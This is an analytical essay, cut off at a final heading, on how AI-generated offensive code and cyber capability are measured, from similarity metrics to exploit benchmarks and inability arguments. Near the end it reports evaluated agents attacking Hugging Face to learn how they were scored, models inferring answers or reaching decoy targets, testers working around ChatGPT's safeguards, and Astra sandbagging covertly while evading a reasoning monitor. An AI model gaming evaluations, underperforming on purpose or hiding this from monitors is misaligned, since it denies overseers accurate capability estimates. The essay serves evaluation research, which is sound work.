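The ranking no longer held when Improta and colleagues put an unrelated description before the one the model had to translate. Qwen2.5-Coder scored 52.6 on METEOR and CodeBERT 52.0, although according to ACCA, 5% of Qwen's outputs and 30% of CodeBERT's were correct. Qwen may have translated the unrelated description as well. METEOR favours recall, so an output that contains the reference along with unwanted instructions loses few marks. Edit distance did better, ranking CodeBERT (63.5) above Qwen (39.5).

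ACCA scores are nearly the same as exact-match scores in this study, whereas the original test of ACCA found a gap of about 18 points between them. Either the models rarely produced a correct alternative to the reference, or ACCA marked the alternatives as incorrect. In the test with an unrelated description, 61.8% of CodeGen's outputs were exact matches, but its ACCA score was 58.2%. This should be impossible if ACCA accepts every exact copy, so the two figures probably cover different sets of outputs. The ACCA scores are best read as approximate.

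The models are also small, with the largest having about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Improta and colleagues left out ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot because those tools' safeguards and terms of use restrict offensive code. Liguori and colleagues had excluded them for similar reasons, so ChatGPT 3.5 in the ACCA study is the only widely used general-purpose chatbot in these experiments. The experiments don't directly show how well overlap metrics would work on code from the far more capable models of late 2026.

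### From correct snippets to complete programs

A snippet is only part of a program, and one mistake can stop the whole program from working. *Can We Generate Shellcodes via Natural Language?* (2022), an earlier study from the same group, measured this effect by having CodeBERT generate 30 complete shellcode programs one snippet at a time and then checking every line by hand.

The model scored 92 out of 100 on BLEU-4, and 93% of its snippets were correct. On average, about 96% of the lines in a program were correct, but only 16 of the 30 programs had no mistakes. The researchers found that 21 programs compiled and could run on the target system, so at least five of those contained a wrong instruction.

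Programs in the study averaged about 27 lines. If each line had an independent 96% chance of being correct, only about 10 of 30 programs that long would be free of mistakes. More than that were correct, which suggests that the mistakes were concentrated in some of the programs. Still, a small error rate on single snippets left mistakes in nearly half of the programs.

People who judge snippets by reading them can also miss errors that appear only in the assembled program. In one of Liguori and colleagues' Python examples, the reference is `for byte in encoder:` and the output is `for bytes in encoder:`, which has an edit-distance similarity of 0.95. They judged the output correct, which is reasonable because a programmer can give a loop variable any name. But if the next line of the program uses `byte`, that line will fail or use an old value.

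## Offensive PowerShell: similarity scores beside the results of running the code

ACCA can work out what an assembly snippet does because the snippet is short and changes little outside the processor. A PowerShell command may open files, start other programs or contact other computers, so researchers have had to run generated commands to find out what they do. Groups at the University of Naples and NOVA University Lisbon have tried this, and their results suggest that code can differ a good deal from its reference and still behave much like it. However, neither group has published script-by-script figures showing whether similarity predicts behaviour.

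### Half the text and most of the events

In a 2024 PowerShell study, Liguori and colleagues trained three small code models, CodeT5+, CodeGPT and CodeGen. The version they call their best, a CodeT5+ model, scored 50.9% on edit-distance similarity, 47.6% on METEOR and 17.4% on BLEU-4. They wrote that it beat earlier results for Python and shell commands on every metric, but the earlier BLEU-4 scores they quote are higher, at 21% and 25%. The scores also aren't comparable, because the languages and reference answers differ.

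A score well above zero can also mean very little. Before the training, the three models mostly answered in Python when asked for PowerShell, but still scored between 8% and 12% on edit distance.

Liguori and colleagues then ran the outputs and their references in a virtual machine and recorded the system events that each one caused. Precision is the share of the output's events that the reference also caused, and recall is the share of the reference's events that the output also caused. An F1 score combines the two:

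F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

They ran every command several times and dropped events that didn't recur, which removed some of the random noise. The table shows the versions they chose for further testing, along with ChatGPT 3.5, which got instructions and an example but no extra training. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Edit-distance similarity | METEOR | BLEU-4 | Parses | Event overlap (F1) |
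|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 50.2 | 47.9 | 18.5 | 91.2 | 88.4 |
| CodeGPT | 50.2 | 45.3 | 21.7 | 98.2 | 88.4 |
| CodeGen | 48.7 | 44.1 | 18.5 | 98.2 | 88.2 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 33.8 | 22.1 | 7.5 | 95.6 | 82.9 |

CodeT5+ had a precision of 97% and a recall of 81%. Its commands caused few events that the references didn't, but missed about a fifth of the events that the references caused.

ChatGPT's METEOR score is about half that of the trained models, but its event overlap is only about five points lower. Its commands may have worked nearly as often but scored lower on METEOR because of their wording. Alternatively, almost any PowerShell command might get a high event overlap. The example in Liguori and colleagues' paper includes events in which PowerShell loads standard Windows libraries, which it does whatever the command is for.

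Suppose starting PowerShell causes 100 events, and two unrelated scripts, one that counts lines and one that prints the date, each add five of their own. The scripts then share 100 of each script's 105 events, an overlap of 95%. Liguori and colleagues don't report the overlap between unrelated commands, so a reader can't tell how much of the 83% or 88% comes from doing the right task.

ChatGPT scored lowest on both text similarity and event overlap, so the averages don't show that similarity ranks models wrongly. Across the four models, the correlation between edit-distance similarity and event overlap is above 0.99, but ChatGPT is an outlier of the kind that made BLEU look reliable in translation. The event scores of the other three models differ by only 0.2 points, too little to rank them.

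The references have faults too. About three of the 113 fail the parse check, a higher rate than for CodeGPT's or CodeGen's outputs. Some references contain placeholders that a user has to fill in, so an exact copy of one might score 100% and still not run.

Liguori and colleagues acknowledge that similarity metrics may not capture whether a command works, and present the parse check and the event comparison as ways to compensate.

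### Two clusters behind RedShell's average

In the first RedShell paper, Bessa and colleagues used the same PowerShell collection to train newer models. Of the three they tried, they chose Qwen2.5-Coder (about 7 billion parameters) because it had the highest similarity scores. The paper measures "semantic correctness" by similarity to the reference, so RedShell's higher scores than ChatGPT 3.5 on every metric mean that its wording was closer to the reference.

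In a November 2025 master's thesis on the same project, Bessa and colleagues report that RedShell's mean edit-distance similarity was 0.56. Individual scores were most often between 0.2 and 0.3 or between 0.8 and 1, so the mean falls between two clusters. The researchers suggest that low-scoring tasks may have been harder, had too few similar examples in the training data, or had several valid solutions. If a task had several valid solutions, some low-scoring commands for it may work.

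Doubling the collection barely changed edit distance, METEOR or ROUGE-L, but it improved BLEU-4 and exact match. The gain in exact match is the easiest to interpret, because code identical to the reference does the same thing when run.

The thesis also gives three outputs as examples of high semantic correctness. One is identical to its reference. Another reproduces its reference in full and then saves the result to a file, which lowers its similarity to 0.55. The third scores 0.64, but it decodes text with a different character encoding from its reference. Text stored in one of these encodings is usually garbled when read in the other, and the description doesn't specify which one the text uses. The output scoring 0.55 therefore seems more likely to work than the one scoring 0.64.

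### Ten tasks scored by hand

In their second paper, Bessa and colleagues write that neither valid syntax nor similarity guarantees that a script has its intended effect. To test the effect directly, they set up a small isolated network and planted weaknesses in its target, a Windows computer. They wrote ten prompts, one for each stage of a simulated attack.

Each script was judged by hand on two criteria. "Effectiveness" meant that it had the intended effect, which is close to functional correctness. "Correctness" meant that it followed the accepted practice of penetration testers, so a script could be effective but incorrect, or the reverse.

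The second paper describes both RedShell and ChatGPT as strongly effective. The thesis gives counts for what appears to be the same test, and adds Qwen2.5-Coder as it was before the RedShell training:

| Model | Had the intended effect | Followed accepted practice | Edit-distance similarity in the earlier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedShell | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.56 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.34 |
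| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | about 0.2 (median) |

ChatGPT had much lower similarity scores than RedShell but produced one more working script. The two tests used different tasks, so these results are less directly comparable than they appear in the table.

The similarity comparison and the ten-task test may also have used different versions of ChatGPT, and they did use different versions of RedShell. In the second paper, Bessa and colleagues give no version number for the ChatGPT they tested on the ten tasks, but the thesis names ChatGPT 3.5 in both tests. The similarity scores come from the 2024 study, in which Liguori and colleagues also name ChatGPT 3.5, but OpenAI could have updated that model before the Lisbon group ran its own test. For RedShell, the similarity comparison used the model trained on the original collection, and the ten tasks used the model trained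 on the larger one, although the two models had nearly the same edit-distance scores.

The test conditions also differed. ChatGPT did not readily answer some of the prompts, so the testers had to explain their purpose or work around its safeguards, which they did not have to do with RedShell.

Comparing Qwen2.5-Coder before and after training is cleaner because the underlying model is the same. Training raised its median similarity from about 0.2 to more than 0.5, but the number of working scripts rose only from six to seven. We would expect this if the model already knew a good deal of PowerShell and mainly learned the style of the collection's scripts.

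Ten tasks are too few to show which model is better. Even if the tasks had been a random sample, which they were not, seven successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 35% to 93%, and eight with a rate from about 44% to 97%. Some of the tasks were also routine, such as decoding a string. The test does show that a model can write working scripts even when its output has low average similarity to one collection.

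### How close the failures were

Two of RedShell's three failures used a wrong web address, and the other used the wrong option names for the version of PowerShell in the test. The thesis reports the edit-distance similarity between each failed script and a corrected version:

| Model | Similarity of failed scripts to their corrected versions |
|---|---|
| RedShell | 0.58, 0.77, 0.79 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 0.42, 0.49 |
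| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 0.38, 0.45, 0.49, 0.63 |

Each of RedShell's three failed scripts was closer to its corrected, working version than RedShell's average output was to its reference. This is partly because each corrected version started from the failed script.

Bessa and colleagues use these figures to estimate repair effort. They expect a professional to replace the web addresses anyway, but a novice might be stuck on a script that is 79% similar to a working one.

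The stages also depended on one another. All three models failed the first stage, downloading a tool the next stage needed. Bessa and colleagues scored each stage separately but noted that an early failure could prevent later stages from working. RedShell's seven working scripts therefore do not mean it could have completed 70% of the attack without help.

### Comparing which detection rules a script triggers

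In *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware*, Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues (2026) extended the Naples group's work to longer programs. They added 817 malicious scripts of up to about 250 lines each to the 1,127 commands from the 2024 study. They trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and tested them on 236 items. By their sampling rule, about 123 of these are scripts and 113, nearly half, are still single commands.

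The descriptions are more detailed than those in the earlier work. Each script comes with a summary and a list of steps, most of which correspond to one or a few lines of code. The test therefore measures a model's ability to turn a detailed plan into code more than its ability to devise one.

For text similarity, Pianese and colleagues replaced BLEU and edit distance with CrystalBLEU and chrF, and kept METEOR. They cite the study by Evtikhiev and colleagues, which found that the older metrics often didn't match programmers' judgments.

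They also switched from comparing raw events to measuring behaviour with Sigma rules, which security researchers write to recognise suspicious activity in a computer's logs. A rule might detect a program that changes a particular setting. They removed rules that a script would trigger simply by starting PowerShell, which addresses the main weakness of the 2024 event scores.

For each item, they compared the set of rules triggered by the output with the set triggered by its reference:

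behavioural overlap = rules triggered by both ÷ rules triggered by either

This measure is also called the Jaccard index. If the reference triggers six rules and the output triggers five of them and no others, the overlap is 5/6, or 0.83.

The best model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had a median overlap of 84.5%. In 48.4% of cases, its output triggered exactly the same rules as the reference. Pianese and colleagues also tested a compressed version of each model, which stores its parameters less precisely so that it can run on cheaper hardware. The table shows how often each model's output triggered exactly the same rules as the reference:

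| Model | Full version | Compressed version |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 48.4% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 46.6% | 39.2% |
| Yi-Coder | 41.3% | 40.2% |
| Unnamed model | 30.8% | 32.0% |

Among the full models, DeepSeek-Coder came first on all three text metrics and on behaviour. Among the compressed models, it still had the highest chrF and METEOR scores and was one point behind Yi-Coder on CrystalBLEU, but Yi-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder matched the references' behaviour more often. Gaps of three or four points could be chance in a test of this size, so this is only weak evidence that the text metrics misranked the compressed models.

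Compressed Yi-Coder also had the best behavioural result, although only 68.6% of its scripts parsed, the lowest rate of all. In this comparison, neither text similarity nor the share of scripts that parsed indicated which model's scripts behaved most like the references.

### The missing correlation

Pianese and colleagues write that generated scripts often diverged from the reference text but still behaved as intended. Their results are compatible with this claim, but they report text scores and behavioural scores as separate distributions. They don't give a script-level correlation between the two, or say how many scripts had low text similarity and high behavioural overlap.

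The distinction matters because, as with translation and ordinary code, very different outputs can have the same average similarity. If the scripts that matched their references' behaviour were all exact copies and the rest shared no text with their references, similarity would predict behaviour perfectly. The average could be the same if every script were 50% similar to its reference, but similarity would then be no help in telling which scripts matched their references' behaviour.

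Researchers have measured how well each metric agrees with human verdicts on single outputs for assembly and Python snippets. None of these four papers, including the 2024 study and the RedShell papers, reports an equivalent figure for PowerShell, although both Naples studies collected text scores and behavioural data on the same test items and could have calculated one.

None of the papers gives an average similarity for wrong PowerShell either, so there is no PowerShell baseline for RedShell's mean of 0.56. That mean is below the averages for wrong assembly and Python outputs.

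### What behavioural overlap leaves open

A high behavioural overlap can hide a decisive error, just as a high text similarity can. Suppose the reference is a backup script that reads a folder, compresses it and copies the result to another disk, and that each of these actions triggers one rule. Here are two possible outputs:

| What the output does | Behavioural overlap | Is there a backup on the other disk? |
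|---|---|---|
| Reads and compresses the folder | 2/3 = 0.67 | No |
| Reads, compresses and copies the folder, then writes a log and sends an email | 3/5 = 0.60 | Yes |

The failing output has the higher overlap because the formula counts every rule equally. Pianese and colleagues found that the median output differed from its reference by one rule, and they describe such cases as near-misses that capture the core of the behaviour. That may often be true, but the count doesn't show whether the differing rule was a detail or the purpose of the script.

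A triggered rule also shows only that a pattern appeared in the logs, not that the script achieved its aim. Of the 198 rules, 28 use PowerShell's own log, which can include the text of the code PowerShell is processing. A rule that searches this text for a telltale phrase could be triggered by a command that then fails. For those rules, behavioural overlap is partly another comparison of text.

Some actions trigger no rule. Pianese and colleagues excluded 24 of the 236 test items because the reference itself triggered none. Other scripts may have had important effects that the rules did not detect.

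Both Naples studies also made the computer unusually easy to attack by switching off the Windows security features that might have blocked the code and installing tools that some scripts needed. The 2026 study simulated a person typing and intercepted all network traffic, answering download requests with made-up files. In that sandbox, a script with a wrong web address would probably have received a file anyway, so two of RedShell's three failures might have looked like successes.

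Pianese and colleagues acknowledge that their sandbox doesn't reproduce a company network with working defences. They tested whether models could reproduce the behaviour of real malicious scripts, not whether the generated code could get past security software. The Lisbon test was more realistic in this respect because the target started with Microsoft's antivirus in its default state, although one of the ten tasks was to disable it.

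Finally, behavioural overlap still depends on a single reference. A script that reaches the same goal another way may trigger different rules and score low, much as ACCA rejected an instruction that swapped two registers instead of copying one. The score can also be too high. If the reference relies on a server that no longer exists or a program that the test computer lacks, it may stop halfway, and a generated script that stops at the same point would then have 100% overlap, although neither finished its job.

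## What cyber evaluations accept as evidence of capability

The PowerShell sandbox studies still needed a reference script to define the correct behaviour. Companies and governments deciding whether a model is dangerous usually give it a target instead and check whether the attack worked. None of the documents examined from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and AISI uses edit distance, BLEU or METEOR to judge whether a model can attack a system. The closest case in a major cyber evaluation is Meta's CyberSecEval, whose first version used BLEU for a secondary purpose.

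### Thresholds and the evidence for them

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High without first sufficiently reducing the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

A model can reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in two ways. Without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and develop working exploits for them (code or input that takes advantage of a flaw). Or, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target. Both conditions concern what happens to the target, so the wording of the model's code is irrelevant.

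The cyber threshold in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is less specific. A model reaches it by giving attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI. A test score alone can't show whether a model has reached the threshold, because that also depends on who the attackers are and what they could do without the model. Google runs "early warning evaluations" and sets alert thresholds, which are meant to show that a model may reach the cyber threshold before the next full assessment. If a model reaches none of the framework's levels, Google treats its risk as acceptable because it should lack the necessary capabilities, which is an inability argument.

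OpenAI's decisions about its Astra model show how such judgements use lower and upper bounds on capability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra. It had not yet shown that the model had reached that level, but it could no longer defend an upper bound below it, so it paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

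*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes tests by experts in which Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working exploits. These results gave OpenAI a lower bound on Astra's cyber capability by 1 September. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and released it two days later with stronger safeguards.

Developers also run tests that have less influence on these decisions. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) separates evaluations that inform OpenAI's judgement about Critical cyber capability from those it labels informational. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic names four of its cyber evaluations: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147. OpenAI used ExploitBench and ExploitGym for Astra too.

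### BLEU in Meta's CyberSecEval

*Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models write insecure code and whether they agree to help with cyberattacks. It used BLEU only in the tests of insecure code, which concern mistakes a coding assistant might make when helping an honest programmer.

To build those tests, they used a tool with 189 rules to search open-source code for 50 kinds of insecure practice. One such practice is using `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits in the space set aside for it. For each insecure passage, the model wrote its own code from either the ten preceding lines or an English instruction based on the passage. The same tool then checked the model's code for insecure practices.

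A model that writes gibberish could do well on this test, because gibberish contains no recognisable flaw. Bhatt and colleagues therefore calculated BLEU between each output and the original code as an "auxiliary metric" of quality. A model with few insecure outputs but a very low BLEU score might simply be bad at programming.

Among the seven models the researchers tested, those with higher BLEU scores tended to write more insecure code. The researchers speculated that models better at learning patterns also learn more insecure practices from their training data. However, the scoring method could produce the same trend without any difference in skill. The researchers found each reference by detecting an insecure practice in it, so a model that copies the reference gets a perfect BLEU score and fails the security test.

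Suppose the reference is `strcpy(name, input);` and a model writes `snprintf(name, sizeof name, "%s", input);`, which truncates text that doesn't fit in `name`. If the scoring program splits the code at spaces, the two lines share only the token `input);`. The safer line would get a low score for quality because it avoids the mistake in the reference.

The tool that looks for insecure code makes mistakes. Bhatt and colleagues checked 50 outputs by hand in each of eight languages and found that 96% of the outputs the tool flagged were insecure, and that it caught 79% of the insecure ones. On average, it flagged 30% of the models' outputs. If the same error rates applied to the whole test, about 36% of the outputs would actually be insecure.

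For the requests to help with cyberattacks, another language model judged whether each answer would be useful to an attacker. The researchers checked 465 answers by hand and found that 94% of those the judge marked as helpful were helpful, and that the judge caught 84% of the helpful ones. They did not check whether a model's suggestions could be combined into a complete attack, so the result is better evidence of a model's willingness to help than of its ability.

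*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), which Meta's team released four months after the first version, kept the same insecure-code tests. It also added tests of offensive skill, scored by what happened when a program ran. Each task is a program of about 100 lines with a deliberate flaw. The researchers stored an input that triggers the flaw, but only to make sure that the task had a solution. A model gets full marks for any input that brings the program to the required state, whether or not it resembles the stored one. On some tasks, it gets partial marks for meeting some of the conditions.

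In another part of the second version, they asked models to misuse a code interpreter, a tool that runs code a model has written. They had a language model read the resulting code instead of running it, because this was cheaper, safer and easier for other teams to repeat.

Other researchers who use the insecure-code tests have relied on code analysis. *aiXamine* (2025) scores the third version by the percentage of outputs that an analysis tool classifies as safe. Because this score doesn't measure quality, a model can score well by writing code that does nothing, a weakness that BLEU was supposed to address. *PurpCode* (2025) reports replacing CyberSecEval's pattern matching with a different analyser because the patterns can misclassify code as secure or insecure.

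### Checking whether an attack worked

In a capture-the-flag task, evaluators hide a short text, the flag, in a computer system. The model has to get past the system's protections and report the flag. Cybench is a widely used collection of such tasks.

The final check is usually whether the submitted flag exactly matches the correct one, and a flag with 19 of 20 characters right gets no credit. This has little in common with exact match for code. The flag is typically random, so a model can't produce it by writing a plausible answer. The model can use any method to find the flag, and the evaluators don't compare that method with a stored one.

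Scores on these tasks have risen fast. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's capture-the-flag test in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that by September 2026 the company had retired both its own capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench because models scored too high for them to be informative. In CVE-Bench, an agent attacks copies of web applications with published flaws, and a program checks for specified effects, such as a change to a database.

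In tests such as CyberGym, the model must reproduce a flaw that programmers have already repaired. Evaluators run the model's input on the versions of the program from before and after the repair. For example, if the old version of a line counter crashes on an empty file and the repaired version returns 0, an empty file reproduces the flaw.

| Input from the model | Old version | Repaired version | Has the model reproduced the flaw? |
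|---|---|---|---|
| An empty file | Crashes | Returns 0 | Yes |
| A file with seven lines | Returns 7 | Returns 7 | No |
| A file in an unusual format | Crashes | Crashes | No, this is a different fault |

The check requires two versions of the program but no reference input. Any file that causes the right crash passes.

Exploitation tests go further, because making a program crash is easier than taking control of it. ExploitBench covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets the faulty source code, the repair and a short description of the flaw, but no example of a working exploit. A program checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control. The model has five attempts at each flaw, and its score for that flaw is:

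- 1, if any attempt gains full control
- otherwise, the number of different signs of progress across the five attempts ÷ 16

The final score is the average over all 41 flaws. Like an average similarity score, it doesn't show how many attempts fully worked. But even the partial marks depend on what happened when the code ran, whereas a similarity score depends on wording.

OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100%, which means that at least one of its five attempts succeeded completely for every flaw. The table gives this and other results for Astra and its predecessor from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a summary of OpenAI's figures:

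| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit known flaws in V8 | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, newer flaws | Exploit V8 flaws disclosed from June to August 2026 | 11.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | Turn known flaws into working exploits | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in JavaScript engines | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out what a program does without its source code | 55.9% | 88.0% |

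The percentages aren't comparable between tests because the tasks and scoring rules differ. They also depend on how many attempts are allowed. Astra solved 88.0% of the SRE-Bench tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four.

### Whole networks and human attackers

A real attack usually involves several computers, so evaluators also test models on cyber ranges. Designers often plant a weakness in the range so that there is an attack route to find.

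*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published by AISI on 1 December 2026, describes the institute's newest range, Zero Energy, as a company network whose design had been through a security review. AISI planted no route in the network, and the test is whether a model can discover and use one anyway. Evaluators could not have used an overlap metric because there is no stored solution to compare with the model's output.

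Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed the attack in all 12 of its runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the results for the other two models. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed none.

These results are strong evidence for a lower bound on the models' capability. However, they come from one network, and even there, 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could get the models to do.

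Human uplift studies measure how much a model improves a person's performance. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) gave novices and experts capture-the-flag tasks, with Meta's Llama 3 405B as an assistant. They found no statistically significant improvement in task completion rates compared with people who had only search engines.

The model may still have made a difference. Success rates varied so much between participants that the study could have detected only a large effect, and Wan and colleagues thought novices might have benefited slightly. The finding also applies only to that 2024 model.

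Another difficulty with uplift studies, according to Goemans and colleagues, is that volunteers may be less determined than real attackers or work under different constraints. They recommend automated tests as well, because a skilled attacker could build an agent that does more with the model than a person could by chatting with it.

### When a successful test is misleading

Evaluators who run an attack don't have to guess from its text whether it works. They can still draw the wrong conclusion if the checking program is faulty, the solution was in the model's training data, or the model passed the check without doing the intended task.

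SEC-bench Pro contains 183 flaws in the JavaScript engines of two browsers. Its public checker compares how an input affects faulty and repaired builds, much like the line counter test. OpenAI found that this checker could not identify the cause of a crash accurately enough, which limited the scores a model could get. OpenAI added a second AI agent to examine each attempt and test whether repairing the intended part of the source code would stop the crash. This probably makes the grading more accurate, though the score now depends partly on another model's judgement.

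Leaked solutions are harder to deal with, because a model may have learned about a published flaw during training. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw that OpenAI had given it, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to take control of the program. This is valid evidence that Astra can break into that program, but poor evidence that it can exploit an unfamiliar flaw from a description.

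OpenAI therefore built the newer version of ExploitBench from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training cutoff. Astra's score fell from 100% to 39.0%. Leaked solutions may not explain the whole drop, since the newer flaws could be harder, and OpenAI describes the new score as a rate of full control without mentioning partial credit. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws, whose solutions can't have leaked.

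A model may also reach the right answer by a shortcut. This also happens outside cyber tests. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, some unfinished versions of Astra inferred how many answers were correct from the name of a variable on the test computer. The risk is greater in cyber tests because the models are good at breaking into computers. During a July 2026 evaluation, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face when they were supposed to be working on ExploitGym tasks. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

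OpenAI later tested for similar behaviour by placing decoy targets in the computer system surrounding the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, and it still solved some tasks legitimately. These results reduce the worry that Astra got its ExploitGym score by cheating, but they cover only the shortcuts that OpenAI thought to set up.

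An exploit that works in a test may not work elsewhere. ExploitBench keeps many of V8's normal protections, but OpenAI notes that it does not test a complete browser. The programs in Meta's exploitation tests are far smaller than real software. Zero Energy's network design had a security review, which makes the test more realistic, but real companies may also have staff who notice an intruder and respond.

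### What it takes to claim that a model cannot attack

Goemans and colleagues build their inability argument from a chain of claims, each with its own evidence and known ways to fail. They start with a risk model, which consists of an attacker, a type of attack and a target.

In the main example, the attacker has some technical knowledge but no security expertise, and wants to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the AI system would not raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next category of attacker.

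| Claim | Possible evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has considered the easiest ways to cause harm with the model | Expert analysis and outside review | Some methods of attack may be secret |
| Poor results on the test tasks mean poor results in real attacks | Experiments with people of different skill levels, and expert judgement | Evaluators may choose tasks that the model is bad at |
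| The model's score is too low to raise the attacker to the next level | Test results and independent checks | Evaluators may run the test incorrectly or misread the results |
| Evaluators brought out the model's best performance | Records of their methods, and extra training for the tasks | Attackers may have better methods or data |

The easiest attacks come first because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. Goemans and colleagues suggest one set of capture-the-flag challenges for finding flaws and another for exploiting them. Evaluators would measure how well people at each skill level do with only internet search. If apprentices solved 40% of the tasks, for instance, a non-expert using the model would have to solve fewer than 40%.

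This argument covers only familiar kinds of attack. Nobody can test a model on an attack that nobody has thought of, so Goemans and colleagues require developers to watch for new methods after release and be ready to take the model offline. They admit that commercial pressure could make a developer reluctant to take it offline. Doing so would not work for a model with downloadable weights.

The argument as a whole is also less certain than any one of its claims. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false, but suggest that future versions could assign probabilities. If an argument depended on five independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 59%.

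### How much elicitation is enough

Goemans and colleagues say that the amount of elicitation should depend on the attacker. Testing whether a model helps novices may need only modest effort, while testing whether it helps skilled attackers should involve the best known methods. These include better prompts, tools such as a web browser, software that lets the model work as an agent, and training on relevant examples. Evaluators should repeat the process until they have removed avoidable failures and further work brings little improvement.

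Evaluators may still get less out of a model than an attacker could. A government might have a private collection of software flaws to train the model on. Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend setting the pass mark low enough to leave a margin for improvement. Google likewise accepts that other groups may put much more effort than it does into bringing out dangerous capabilities, and concludes that its evaluations need to be conservative.

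In Meta's 2024 test of autonomous attacks, Wan and colleagues had Llama 3 405B attempt the stages of a simulated attack on a Windows virtual machine, and it made little progress. They listed as a limitation that they had not tried extra training, additional tools or more elaborate agent software. Because Meta released the model's weights, anyone who downloaded them could have tried all of these. The test is evidence that the model failed in that set-up, but it does not set an upper bound on what others could do with the model.

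Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly in one of OpenAI's biology tests, but its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct. OpenAI uses such adjusted scores as a conservative upper limit on how well the model could have done. Evaluators can instead test a version without safeguards, as AISI did for Zero Energy.

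A more worrying possibility is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought leading models were very unlikely to be capable of this. As a safeguard, they suggested training the model on examples of success, but warned that this might not bring out a hidden ability.

By September 2026, OpenAI had evidence that Astra could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on request. When OpenAI told Astra to do so on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then used another AI system to check Astra's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, this monitor caught fewer than 11% of the questions on which Astra had sandbagged, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol.

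OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra sandbagging covertly if Astra tried. Astra was following instructions in these tests, so they are not evidence that it underperforms on its own initiative. But they do mean that a developer who wants to use a low score as an upper bound on capability can no longer assume that the model was trying its best.

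## Whether similarity can bound what an attacker could run

Sandbagging can make any test underestimate a model's capability. Overlap metrics can mislead even without sandbagging, because working code can get a low score and broken code a high one. A similarity score could still support a claim about capability if similarity tracked function closely enough. How closely it would need to do so depends on whether the claim is a lower or an upper bound.

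### The two arguments

A lower-bound argument from similarity has two premises:

- The model's outputs score above some threshold.
- Every output above that threshold works.

If both are true, the model can write working code, at least for tasks like those in the test. Bessa and colleagues nearly make this argument when they conclude that RedShell's snippets have high "semantic correctness", but they also say that similarity doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour.

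An upper-bound argument needs more:

- The model's outputs all score below some threshold.
- No output below that threshold works.
- The evaluators brought out the model's best performance.
- Failure on the test tasks implies failure in real attacks.

Anyone making an inability argument has to defend the claims about elicitation and real attacks. Only evaluators who grade by similarity instead of running the code also have to defend the claim that low-scoring code never works.

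Published scores are usually averages, which causes trouble before anyone chooses a threshold. If a model's outputs average 0.56, as RedShell's did, at least one of them scored 0.56 or more. Because no score can exceed 1, the average also sets a minimum for the share of outputs above a lower threshold t:

smallest possible share above t = (average − t) ÷ (1 − t)

An average of 0.56 guarantees that at least 12% of the outputs (0.06 ÷ 0.50) score 0.50 or higher. It doesn't guarantee that any output reaches a threshold above 0.56, because every output could have scored exactly 0.56. The lower-bound argument would therefore hold only if all PowerShell code scoring above about 0.56 works.

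### Why no threshold works

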